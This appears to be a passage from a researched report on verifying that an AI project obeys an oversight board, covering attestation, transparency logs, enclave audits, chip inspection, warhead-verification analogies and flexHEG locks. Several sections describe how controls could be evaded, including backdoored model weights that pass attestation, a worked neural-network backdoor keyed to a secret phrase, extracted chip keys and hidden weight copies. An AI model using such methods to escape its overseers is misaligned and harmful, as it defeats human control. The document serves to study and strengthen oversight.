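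The developers first disabled the pool because a direct repair might have shown attackers where the flaw was. They had it working again by 3 June. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) quotes the disclosure's admission that, because Orchard hides payments, there is no cryptographic way to prove whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. A handover mechanism that keeps the board's commands confidential could have the same problem, since the secrecy might also hide a forged command.

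### A new key, but not an old model

The nine-member board in the invented example could use a joint setup to create its signing key. This would remove the need for a dealer who knows the whole key. Instead, each member deals out a small secret of their own. In a two-of-three version with arithmetic modulo 11, the members might choose these lines:

- Member 1: 2 + 5x
- Member 2: 8 + x
- Member 3: 4 + 3x

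Each member privately sends every other member the value of their line at the recipient's position, x = 1, 2 or 3. Each member then adds the values received to the value of their own line at their own position. The totals are 1, 10 and 8, which lie on the line 3 + 9x, so the joint key is 3. No member chose this key or has to calculate it. The members can also produce the matching public key without learning the private one. They publish 2² = 4, 2⁸ = 3 and 2⁴ = 16 (mod 23), and multiplying these gives 8, which is 2³.

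The guarantee differs from Zcash's because the board needs to use its key, so the members keep their shares instead of destroying them. In the five-of-nine version, any five dishonest members could work out the key. The members would also need proofs that nobody had dealt bad shares, and software from more than one source. With those in place, the project's staff could run the building, the network and the coordinating server without learning the key.

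The board has to create the key this way from the start. If the project made an earlier key that the chips still accept, that key will keep working even after a ceremony creates a second one.

A joint setup can't help with the model's weights either. The project trained the model on its own computers, so it had a complete, readable copy before the board existed. The board could encrypt the official copy with its new key, but any copy the project had saved earlier would still run.

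## Proving remotely what software a server runs: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A jointly created signing key can stop the project from forging the board's commands. But those commands go to servers in the project's own buildings, and the board can't see what software the servers run, so the project could publish one program and run another. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having a processor sign a statement of which software it is running, which people can check from a distance.

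Apple has built a public service around this idea, called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Its servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, and Apple claims that not even its own staff can read what users send there.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation needs a processor with protected execution hardware, which isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own software, and encrypts the program's memory. The isolated area is an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave proves its contents to an outsider:

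1. The manufacturer burns a unique secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the lowest level up to the application. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurements and a temporary public key that the enclave has just created.
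4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its random number to make sure the report isn't an old one, and compares the measurements with the hashes it expected.
5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its data with the temporary key, so that only this enclave can read it.

In step 2, earlier software records the operating system's hash before the operating system runs, so an altered version can't hide its presence. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the procedure on a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H200, one of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI calculations. That is fast enough for the board to ask for a new report whenever it renewed a chip licence.

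The verifier also has to know which hashes to expect. If the software has a reproducible build, the verifier can build it and calculate the hashes without asking the project. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, which the manufacturer keeps secret. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the manufacturer for these, and point out that every customer gets the same version, so a server's operator can't prepare a special version to target a particular user.

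Attestation doesn't keep a server running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to the protected hardware in AMD's processors, notes that the host can shut down an enclave at any time. If the handover happened only when an attested program took some action on 1 January 2031, the old leadership could prevent it by shutting down the server. Chips that stop working without a licence are safer in this respect, because an interruption leaves the project with less power.

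### How a phone decides which servers to trust

A large AI model has to process requests unencrypted, so Apple couldn't encrypt them end to end. Apple's original design paper, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes servers with Apple's own chips and a stripped-down version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which administrators of ordinary servers rely on. The servers load only code that Apple has signed in advance.

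Apple promised to publish every version of the software it puts into service and to enter the measurements in a transparency log, a public record where entries can be added but can't be removed or altered without detection. The user's device enforces part of this promise. Before sending a request, it checks the attestations of several servers and encrypts the request only for those whose measurements match an entry in the log. If an administrator started a server with unlogged software, no correctly working device would send it a request.

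Outsiders can compare the published software with the log and run it on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that the start-up process and the core of the operating system differ slightly there, so researchers study a close copy of the server software. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple has also released source code for some components, including the one that handles attestation, and pays between $50,000 and $1 million for serious flaws. Researchers have to examine most of the rest as binaries, which takes more work than reading source code but means that a mismatch like the one in xz can't mislead them.

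A phone could also connect to a server whose hardware has been tampered with. To guard against this, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer present. Apple issues a certificate for the key in the server's chip only after these checks, and phones do not send data to servers without one.

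Apple (2026) has published an outside auditor's report on this process for the year to April 2026. People from three Apple teams must take part when the company issues certificates, and each server must pass five checks. The auditor concluded that the controls were effective, but did not examine Apple's phones, the integrity of its AI services, or the physical security of the sites Apple rents from three data-centre companies. Anyone outside a few named groups, such as business customers, must agree not to rely on the report before reading it. A government considering a handover deal would need an auditor whose findings it could rely on.

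### One company in every role

Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the servers' software and runs the log. It also writes the phone software that blocks connections to servers running unlogged software. This arrangement protects reasonably well against hackers and rogue employees, but it would be much weaker against Apple itself. A dishonest Apple could certify a key that it kept on an ordinary computer and use it to sign false reports about what a server was running. It could also send out a phone update that skipped the check, although researchers who examine phone software might notice.

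The user-side check is the easiest of these jobs to give to someone other than the builder. In the invented example, the nine-member board could commission its own program to verify the servers' reports, run it on its own computers, and refuse to sign licences for any server that failed the check.

Apple plans for attackers who have physical access to a server, partly by hiding which user sent which request. An independent company relays the requests so that Apple's servers don't see the user's network address, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. Someone who had broken into one server therefore couldn't direct a chosen person's requests to it. This protection depends on each user being one among many. A handover mechanism wouldn't have it, because everyone at the project would know which machines ran the enforcement model.

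### Apple's move into Google's data centres

Tom's Hardware's *Apple's Houston-built AI servers now shipping* reported in October 2025 that Apple had started shipping PCC servers from a factory in Houston. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its most demanding AI features would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, with Google's Titan security chip.

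Apple now keeps a record of every Google machine in the system, which Apple can add to but not secretly edit. If a component could leak user data, its attestation relies on keys from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest manufacturer should not be able to fake it alone by certifying a false key. Researchers in Apple's bounty programme are due to get access to live servers in a research mode. Google Cloud says the software underneath Apple's is open source. All of these changes would be useful in a handover mechanism.

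Apple is still the only party that can approve software for the servers, so it keeps control of updates. It also said it would phase in the protections over a summer preview period, so the first requests may have gone to servers that lacked some of them.

Verifiers also have more to inspect. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' published policies, recorded a large revision of Apple's security guide on 7 July 2026. The new table of contents, as ConductAtlas captured it, covers image generation, speech, analysis of home security videos, and AI agents that use tools over several turns of a conversation. Servers can now verify other servers on a phone's behalf. The guide also describes settings and files that can change a server's behaviour after it starts. A verifier who has approved a program would need to know which settings it accepts, since a hash of the program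 may not show that someone has changed one.

### What a log can and can't prevent

A transparency log combines hashes in a tree. Suppose the log contains eight software releases. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, which gives four new hashes. Hashing those in pairs gives two, and hashing those two together gives the root, a single hash that depends on all eight releases.

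To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: those for release 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The verifier hashes release 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and should arrive at the published root. The same proof for a log with a million releases would take only 20 hashes. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged.

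But an operator could keep two logs, showing its victim one with a malicious release and everyone else a clean one. OSS NA's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes the usual defence, in which independent witnesses each check that a new root extends the previous one. If phones accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator can't keep a separate log for one victim without the witnesses' help.

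Phones would still immediately accept a malicious version if Apple signed it and entered it in the log. The log guarantees only that the entry stays there for people to find. Google, which keeps a similar log for some of its Android apps, points out that logging is a separate step from signing, so an attacker who steals the signing key still has to get the malicious software logged. Google asks outsiders to monitor the log for tampering. A draft internet standard, IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), likewise presents such logs as a way to hold software makers accountable, since they can't delete or alter their entries, but this works only if someone reads the entries.

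So a verifier has to watch for new entries, obtain and examine the software behind each one, and compare the root with the roots that others have seen. It also needs a way to act on a bad entry. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a version and publishing the software, unless a relevant update comes out sooner. For a privacy service, the prospect of exposure three months later is still a strong deterrent. But a handover override may need to work only once, and with monthly licences a malicious version could run for three months before anyone outside had a chance to examine it. The board could instead sign licences only for servers whose software had been public for 60 days.

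### A backdoored program gets a valid report

Attestation gives good evidence that a server is running the software someone checked, but it doesn't show that the software is harmless. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the software contains a backdoor, the processor measures the backdoor along with everything else and signs an accurate report. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, adds that when a program is secret, outsiders learn only that a program with a certain hash is running, and have to take the developer's word for what it does.

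The same is true of a model's weights. Apple protects its model files against changes in the same way as its code, and a verifier could ask for their hash in the report. That would address one danger the security firm Trail of Bits raised in *PCC* (2024), that an attacker might swap a model's weights as the server loads them. But the hash can't expose a trigger that the controlling project trained in from the start. A server running the backdoored weights would pass every attestation, so a verifier has to examine the model to find the trigger.

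### Tests on a model that the tester can't see

Examining a model usually requires one side to reveal a secret. Developers don't want to hand over weights that were expensive to train, and testers don't want to share their questions, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to pass. An enclave could hold both secrets, since each side can check what software it runs before sending anything.

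Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer and the auditor each verify the enclave's report, then the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. Someone who later uses the model in another enclave can get a signed statement that the answer came from the model with that score. A board could use that second statement to confirm that the enforcement model running in 2031 is the one that auditors tested in 2030.

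Schnabl and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small public model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They used Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, so they had to compress the model to make it fit.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
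| Same number of processor cores, no enclave, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, full-precision model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU, mostly because the enclave ran on ordinary processors. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the GPU. Even a factor of 48 might be acceptable for a one-off audit of an enforcement model. The compression is more worrying, because a dishonest builder might be able to hide behaviour that appears only in the full model.

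GPUs with protected hardware should remove most of this overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two language models on one such GPU under heavy load and found that protection reduced the number of requests it could handle by between 11.5% and 20.2%. Companies are starting to offer services that use this protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the approved versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the available GPU protection suited checks on a single GPU, while companies train their leading models on hundreds or thousands at once.

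Trask and colleagues tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with confidential prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 rehearsal had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions. Their method lets each side hide parts of its code, because the system restricts the hidden parts to approved operations that can't send data out.

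Secret tests help against a dishonest builder, who can't prepare the model for questions it has never seen. But Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so verifiers should specify in advance which audits they require. Running a test inside an enclave also doesn't make it better at finding a trigger. Imamura's design could also handle audits that analyse the weights directly, but their results would be only as reliable as the method of analysis.

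### When the suspect owns the machine

In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the model and the data centre, so the evaluators had to rely on hardware in Google's possession to keep their prompts from Google. Trask and colleagues say that this protection fails if the host of the machine and the manufacturer of the chip work together.

The main objection to attestation is that it depends on a secret inside a chip, which the manufacturer and the machine's owner are best placed to get around. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that AMD's design assumes the manufacturer is honest and that whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the hardware. But the host is usually also the company whose software and administrators the design treats as hostile. A customer of a large cloud company can probably accept this odd division of trust, since the company has many customers and a reputation to lose.

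In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets protected by current Intel and AMD processors, in one case with low-cost equipment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the secrets included a key Intel machines use to prove they are genuine.

The manufacturers say they do not claim to protect against such attacks. Asad and colleagues think the results support this exclusion because they show why the host has to be trusted. They also note that AMD has added a start-up check against one type of attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a proper fix would need new hardware, and that machines in well-guarded data centres are safer in the meantime because an attacker has to reach them first.

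These are fair points if the attacker is a thief, but the controlling project already has the machines and employs the guards. Its engineers could spend several months taking a server apart. If they obtained the key, the project's false reports would carry genuine signatures, and a verifier in another country would see nothing unusual. Attestation from such a machine still rules out cheating by software alone and means that people with rare skills would have to know about any cheating, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for much more.

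### Joint custody and several vendors

One proposed remedy is to add evidence of the machine's location. *TEE Anchor* suggests that the organisation hosting a server should vouch for it, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assurance that a protected machine is running in a known data centre. Both would help customers who trust the data centre's operator. If the controlling project is itself the operator, its endorsement adds nothing, so someone else has to control the building.

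*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, proposes that rival states jointly secure small groups of machines in enclosures that reveal tampering. For the nine-member board, this might mean a server room that opens only when the board's guards and the project's guards are both present, with each side running its own cameras. The project could then no longer repair its machines unobserved. It might refuse this arrangement, particularly if it feared that the board's guards would steal the weights.

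Joint custody protects against the owner but not against a manufacturer that put a weakness in the chip before delivery. Using several vendors helps with that. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different companies' hardware, so that people can later choose which result to believe. But every machine then holds a copy of the secrets. If each of three vendors independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised, so that every result could be false, is about one in 8,000. The chance that at least one is compromised and could leak the weights or the tests is about 14%. If all three machines are in a room that the project alone controls, the chances aren't independent, because the same engineers could attack all of them.

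Baker and colleagues also recommend publishing the designs of chips' security components so that outsiders could compare them with the finished chips. They expect that states could get around both checks built into chips and monitoring devices attached to them until much more research has been done. They therefore want several independent layers of evidence, including power meters, devices that record traffic between chips, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

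Some of those layers would be necessary even if attestation were perfect. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the machines a state has declared from making sure it has no others. A server produces a report only when somebody knows to ask for it, so the project could let the board attest every listed machine while running a second copy of the weights elsewhere.

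## Inspecting hardware its owner built: warhead verification and AI chips

Remote attestation is trustworthy only if the chip that signs the report is, and a controlling project can open its own servers while the verifier is in another country. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. If one country promises to dismantle some of its warheads, another may want to measure each one first to make sure it is real. The host can't show the inspectors the measurements because they could reveal how the weapon works. If the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, sharing those details could also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So the inspectors have to rely on a device that hides its readings from them and that the host has had a chance to tamper with.

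### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

The usual solution is an information barrier, a system that takes in secret measurements, compares them with criteria both sides have agreed, and shows only an unclassified result, such as a green or red light. The UK, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began developing one together in 2007. According to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), no such pair had tried to collaborate on this kind of research before.

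Their device looks for weapons-grade plutonium. The energies of the gamma rays that plutonium gives off show how much of the metal is plutonium-239 and how much is the slightly heavier plutonium-240. Weapons-grade material has a high proportion of plutonium-239. The exact mix in a warhead may be secret, so the device calculates the ratio internally and reports only whether it is above a threshold. If the threshold were ten to one, samples at twelve to one and thirty to one would both turn on the same green light.

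The designers used standard electronic parts and made the unit light, fairly cheap and battery-powered. The UK government (2010) reported that two prototypes had their first field test in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. A later version measured real plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The team then improved its accuracy and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that weapons-grade plutonium was present.

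But a green light doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a host could put in spare plutonium and keep the weapon. At the two countries' 2011 workshop in London, delegates discussed this as the initialisation problem, the question of how inspectors can know that an item entering the process is what the host claims.

### Certification and authentication

Both sides have to approve the same device, but for different reasons. In certification, the host checks that the device is safe to use near a weapon and can't leak secrets. In authentication, the inspectors check that it works as agreed and that its results are genuine. Some documents use one term for both. The UK government, for example, defines equipment authentication as making sure both parties accept that a device meets an agreed specification, can't acquire sensitive information and can perform only agreed tasks.

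These checks conflict. The host and the inspectors each want to examine the device after the other last touched it, the host in case the inspectors added a transmitter, and the inspectors in case the host rigged the result. Once the device has measured a warhead, its memory may contain secrets, so the host won't want it to leave the site, and the inspectors can't take it home to look for tampering.

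A rigged device, like a backdoored program, could pass every test and still show a green light for any container that held a trace of some harmless radioactive substance the host had chosen.

The British and Norwegian team wrote the device's software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but it needs a compiler, which could hide a backdoor like Thompson's. Assembly code corresponds almost line by line to the machine's instructions, so inspectors could check the translation by hand, but they would find the program itself harder to follow.

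Procedures caused as much trouble as the electronics. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a site run by the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an exercise involving two fictional countries. The British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They withheld the building plans and described the facility ambiguously, which led to misunderstandings. The inspectors left without a suitable inspection strategy. They couldn't move around freely enough to identify possible routes for diverting material. They also learned too little about the containers to judge whether the seals and the detector would work, and too little about the facility to rule out that the host could "spoof" the measurement.

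These hosts were protecting secrets rather than hiding a violation, but they still defeated the inspection. Verifiers of a handover mechanism therefore could not treat obstruction as proof of cheating, and a dishonest project could use security rules to hide its cheating.

The US and the UK had similar trouble in an exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes the confusion and friction that developed because the two sides had different expectations. The monitoring side had not expected to have to justify certain authentication tasks. An inspector who has to explain why she wants to open a particular panel also tells a dishonest host what she suspects.

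In 2015, Norway and the UK still described their device as a research tool and expected real inspections to be challenging. They had not settled how to interpret a result when nobody had disclosed what the object contained. Authenticating a device to both sides' satisfaction and keeping it under watch afterwards were both slow. But they thought designing it jointly had helped.

Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. In their exercises, a helpful and consistent host raised the inspectors' confidence. The two countries warn that inspectors can mistake their trust in a host for confidence in the process. A controlling project could encourage that mistake just by being pleasant to deal with.

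### Letting the inspectors choose

Random selection partly resolves the conflict between the two checks. The host supplies several identical devices, and after delivery the inspectors draw lots to decide which will measure warheads and which they will take home and dismantle. The devices that measure warheads never leave the host's site. The host can't predict the draw, so any device it rigs could be one that the inspectors take apart. The host can also claim a few devices from the draw and dismantle them to look for transmitters.

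The earlier suggestion to buy 20 HSMs and dismantle 19 used the same method. It works only if the host cannot alter or swap a device after the draw, so both sides need to seal or watch the chosen devices.

A small random sample is likely to reveal widespread tampering but to miss a single altered chip. Suppose a project has secretly altered 50 of its 1,000 chips, and inspectors examine 60 at random. The chance that the first chip is clean is 950/1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949/999, and so on. Multiplying the sixty fractions gives about a 4% chance that all 60 are clean, so the inspectors have a little over a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the project has altered only one chip, their chance of finding it is 60 in 1,000, or 6%.

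| Altered chips out of 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 950 |
| 10 | 46% | About 260 |
| 50 | 96% | 57 |

A thorough examination destroys the chip, so examining enough chips to have a 95% chance of catching a single altered one would leave the project with only 50 working chips.

If the number of altered chips stays the same, a sample of a given size is less likely to include one in a larger data centre. With 50 altered chips among 100,000, a sample of 60 would have about a 3% chance of including one, and inspectors would have to destroy about 5,800 chips to raise that chance to 95%.

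Sampling therefore deters overrides that need many altered devices. The old leadership might need thousands of unlicensed chips to run the project's AI at full scale, and if 5,000 of 100,000 chips were altered, a sample of 60 would probably reveal the tampering. But a few dozen altered chips might be enough to keep one copy of the project's best model running in secret, and a single altered device might be enough to leak the board's signing key. For the few devices that store keys or check signatures, a verifier would do better to dismantle most of the batch, or to help design and build the devices.

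### Comparing a chip with its design

All these figures assume that inspectors would recognise an altered chip when they opened it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment that tested this. The researchers were mainly worried that a factory could change the circuits just before production, since many companies design chips but pay someone else to make them.

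The team had the design files and real chips from four generations of manufacturing (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean finer and newer circuits). Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, made small changes to the files instead. His colleagues had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. They prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers. These layers contain the standard cells, small ready-made blocks that carry out logical operations. Software then compared the images with the files, cell by cell.

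The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. It missed three subtle changes at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, about one in 3,000. The team expects a clean room and better microscopes to improve the results.

This is good evidence that imaging works on older, simpler chips. Leading AI chips have much finer circuits and far more of them. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and inspectors would have to resolve each one. A dishonest builder would also look for changes that are barely visible. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) uses the team's published images to study malicious changes that replace one cell with a similar-looking one.

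The team photographed only the lowest layers, so even perfect images could have missed a change confined to the wiring above them. Images of the circuits also don't show firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. The chip's maker can usually replace the firmware long after an inspection, so inspectors need separate evidence of which version is running and who can sign a new one. They also need evidence of any keys and settings that someone writes into the chip after manufacture.

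Inspectors' reliance on the design file is a bigger gap. If the project's engineers put the licence-skipping maintenance mode from the invented example into the design, every chip will contain it and every image will match the file, even if inspectors choose the chips at random.

Someone therefore has to read the design, which is hard to do from the layout alone. Engineers usually write a chip's logic as text, in a hardware description language, and software converts the text into a layout of cells and wires. The layout may not match the text, just as a binary may not match its source code. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the text as an open research problem. Even if the two match, reviewers could miss a flaw visible in the text, as they did in the Swiss Post code.

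### China's accusation against Nvidia

In 2025 the Chinese government publicly accused Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of building an override of this kind into its H20 chip. Nvidia had created the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The chip had only 15–30% of the performance of Nvidia's flagship H100 but accounted for 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that the regulator claimed the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because it contained technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that it told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof.

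A few days later Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips contained any of the three. Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who learned how to use it could disable the chips. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that preserved government access and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Juniper's firewalls support the same point. The risk of misuse is a reason not to install a kill switch, but Nvidia offered no technical evidence that it hadn't installed one.

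The regulator published no technical analysis with its accusation either. It could have settled the matter by demonstrating an H20 that shut down when it received a particular message. Nvidia could not have proved the opposite with any single demonstration. It could have shown Chinese examiners its designs and firmware source code, let them rebuild the firmware, and let them choose chips at random for imaging. That would have been stronger evidence than a blog post, but it would have exposed valuable trade secrets, and a later firmware update could still have added a backdoor.

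A remote shutdown needs a message to reach the chip, so Chinese buyers could mostly protect themselves by blocking outside traffic to their data centres, though this wouldn't stop a timer built into the chip. Verifiers of a handover mechanism can't rely on blocking traffic, because the project owns the machines and its staff could deliver the trigger by hand.

Nobody has publicly settled the dispute, and changes in trade policy soon made it less relevant. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the stronger H200. According to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), few H200s were reaching China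 in late 2026, and Beijing was slow to approve purchases.

### American plans to track exported chips

The US moved closer to the kind of tracking that had worried the Chinese regulator. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional press release, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepts some existing business practices as security measures.

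By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence legislation, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to keep the bill in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed. She wrote that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

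Nvidia already had a tool that could do some of this. In December 2025 it announced optional data-centre monitoring software that reads data from the chips but can't change their settings. Nvidia repeated in the announcement that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. According to TechInformed, the software would estimate a chip's location partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

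The estimate works because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's attestation key and answers from a computer close to the server.

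The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, can also check firmware by remote attestation, which Nvidia says it does daily or on demand. These checks could reveal firmware changes made by a customer or a thief, but not anything Nvidia put there itself, because Nvidia supplies both the certificates and the reference values. The checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, which do not include the H20.

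On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the US that rent out AI computing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would continue to check customers' sites after shipment. The tool was optional at first, but within a year it had become a condition for some customers. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because tracking that customers know about is not a hidden override. But it shows how quickly a supplier can add conditions to hardware that people already depend on.

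### A lock that rivals could inspect together

If one company designed a licence lock, everyone else would, like the regulator, have to check hardware they did not design. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to avoid this by giving each AI chip a separate lock that parties that distrust each other could design and inspect together.

The main part of a flexHEG is a secure processor placed between the AI chip and its connections to other chips. Data has to pass through this processor, which can check it against a set of rules and cut the connection if the chip breaks them. Baker and colleagues discuss flexHEGs as a type of network monitor. They think some such devices could be added to existing AI chips, while the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. The secure processor would be much simpler than the AI chip. If its makers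 used an older manufacturing process, inspectors could examine it with the kind of imaging that worked well in Bochum.

An enclosure protects both chips from the owner. To make it tamper-evident, inspectors might coat the joints with glitter paint, photograph the random pattern, and check at the next visit that it hasn't changed. A tamper-responding enclosure also has sensors that erase the secure processor's keys when someone drills into the case, so the AI chip no longer runs. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still need to design and manufacture tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

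The British and Norwegian experience suggests that this will take a long time. Their device only had to give a single yes-or-no result about one metal, and after eight years its designers still didn't consider it ready for real inspections. A secure processor would have to keep up with the traffic of a leading AI chip, and it would be surrounded by engineers who might want to defeat it.

If the lock did work, its rules would determine what the chips could do. For the nine-member board, one rule might require a current licence with five signatures, and another might block any model whose weights don't match the audited version's hash. "Flexible" means that people can change the rules after installation. This is useful because nobody in 2027 can foresee every situation the board will face in 2031, but it is also a form of update authority. Whoever can sign new rules can cancel the handover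 without touching the hardware.

The board could make changing the rules harder than renewing a licence. If a change needed seven signatures out of nine, any three members could block it, and the old leadership would have to control seven seats instead of five to abolish the licence rule. The designers could build the seven-signature requirement permanently into the circuits, so no later vote could weaken it. They could not then repair a mistake in that part, much like the owners of the frozen Parity wallets.

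The power to stop chips also needs limits. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With an expiring licence, by contrast, the chips stop unless enough people sign. If five of nine signatures are needed, any five members could shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and an outsider could do the same by keeping five members from signing for a month. A grace period would protect services that depend on the AI, but it would also give the old leadership more time to run the chips without the board's consent.

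## Audits of language models with a planted hidden objective

The enforcement model could obey the wrong people even if inspectors confirm that every chip matches its design and every server runs the published software. To rule this out, someone has to examine the model itself. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from experiments in which one group of researchers gives a model a hidden objective and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

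### Why reading weights is unlike reading code

In ordinary code, separate lines would check who sent an order and whether the date had passed. A neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, does the same job with sums. In a tiny one, let A be 1 if the order comes from the old leadership and B be 1 if the date has passed. The network obeys whenever this score is above zero:

1.5 − A − B

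The score falls below zero only when A and B are both 1, so the network refuses the old leadership after the date and obeys in every other case. Now suppose the builder adds an input C, which is 1 when the message contains a secret phrase:

1.5 − A − B + C

After the date, an order from the old leadership scores 0.5 if it comes with the phrase, and the network carries it out. The entire backdoor is the coefficient of C, which is 1 but would be 0 if the builder were honest.

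An auditor could spot that 1 because this network has only three inputs, all labelled. In a real model, a unit's inputs are the unlabelled outputs of thousands of other units. Training also tends to spread a pattern such as "contains the phrase" over many units, each of which also helps with unrelated tasks. An auditor can read every weight exactly and still not know what any of them is for, so auditors look for indirect evidence in the training data, the model's behaviour and its internal activity.

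### The auditing game of March 2025

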